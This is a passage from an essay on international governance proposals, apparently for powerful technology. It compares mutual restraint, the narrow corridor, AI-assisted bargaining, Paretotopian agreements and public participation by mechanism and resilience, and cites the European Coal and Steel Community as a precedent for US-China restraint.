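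| Wider participation | Laws with public support | Little | Public influence, with limited leverage |
| AI-assisted bargaining | The state | Little | Audits and public records |
| Paretotopian agreements | Nothing | Large shared gains | A weaker motive before anyone has won |

Mutual restraint is the only proposal with a substantial mechanism in every column. The narrow corridor and AI-assisted bargaining address the first objection within a country, but they rely on a capable state and do little about the race. Paretotopian agreements add something Deudney's theory lacks, a reason rivals might accept restraints. Through participation, people could help decide what the restraints should be and become more willing to obey them.

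A mechanism also has to keep working after something goes wrong. Schmachtenberger's word "attractor" implies an order that recovers from a disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A narrow path or corridor may be more like a ridge, where a pushed marble rolls away. For example, a terrorist attack could lead voters to accept permanent surveillance, and a scandal about surveillance could lead them to abolish useful inspections. To recover, an order needs people with both an incentive and the power to resist such changes. The states in Deudney's union had both. Citizens in the corridor have both only while the state still depends on them, and a citizens' assembly has very little power to resist if a company can ignore its advice.

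Mutual restraint still needs a way to begin, and the European Coal and Steel Community may be one answer to Inoguchi's objection. In 1951, six years after the Second World War, France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries, which they would need for another war, under a common authority. It could fine companies directly, but it had no army and relied on national authorities to enforce its decisions. The members extended their cooperation to other areas over several decades. But they had American protection, and West Germany was still under Allied occupation when it signed. The United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them if the other breaks an agreement.
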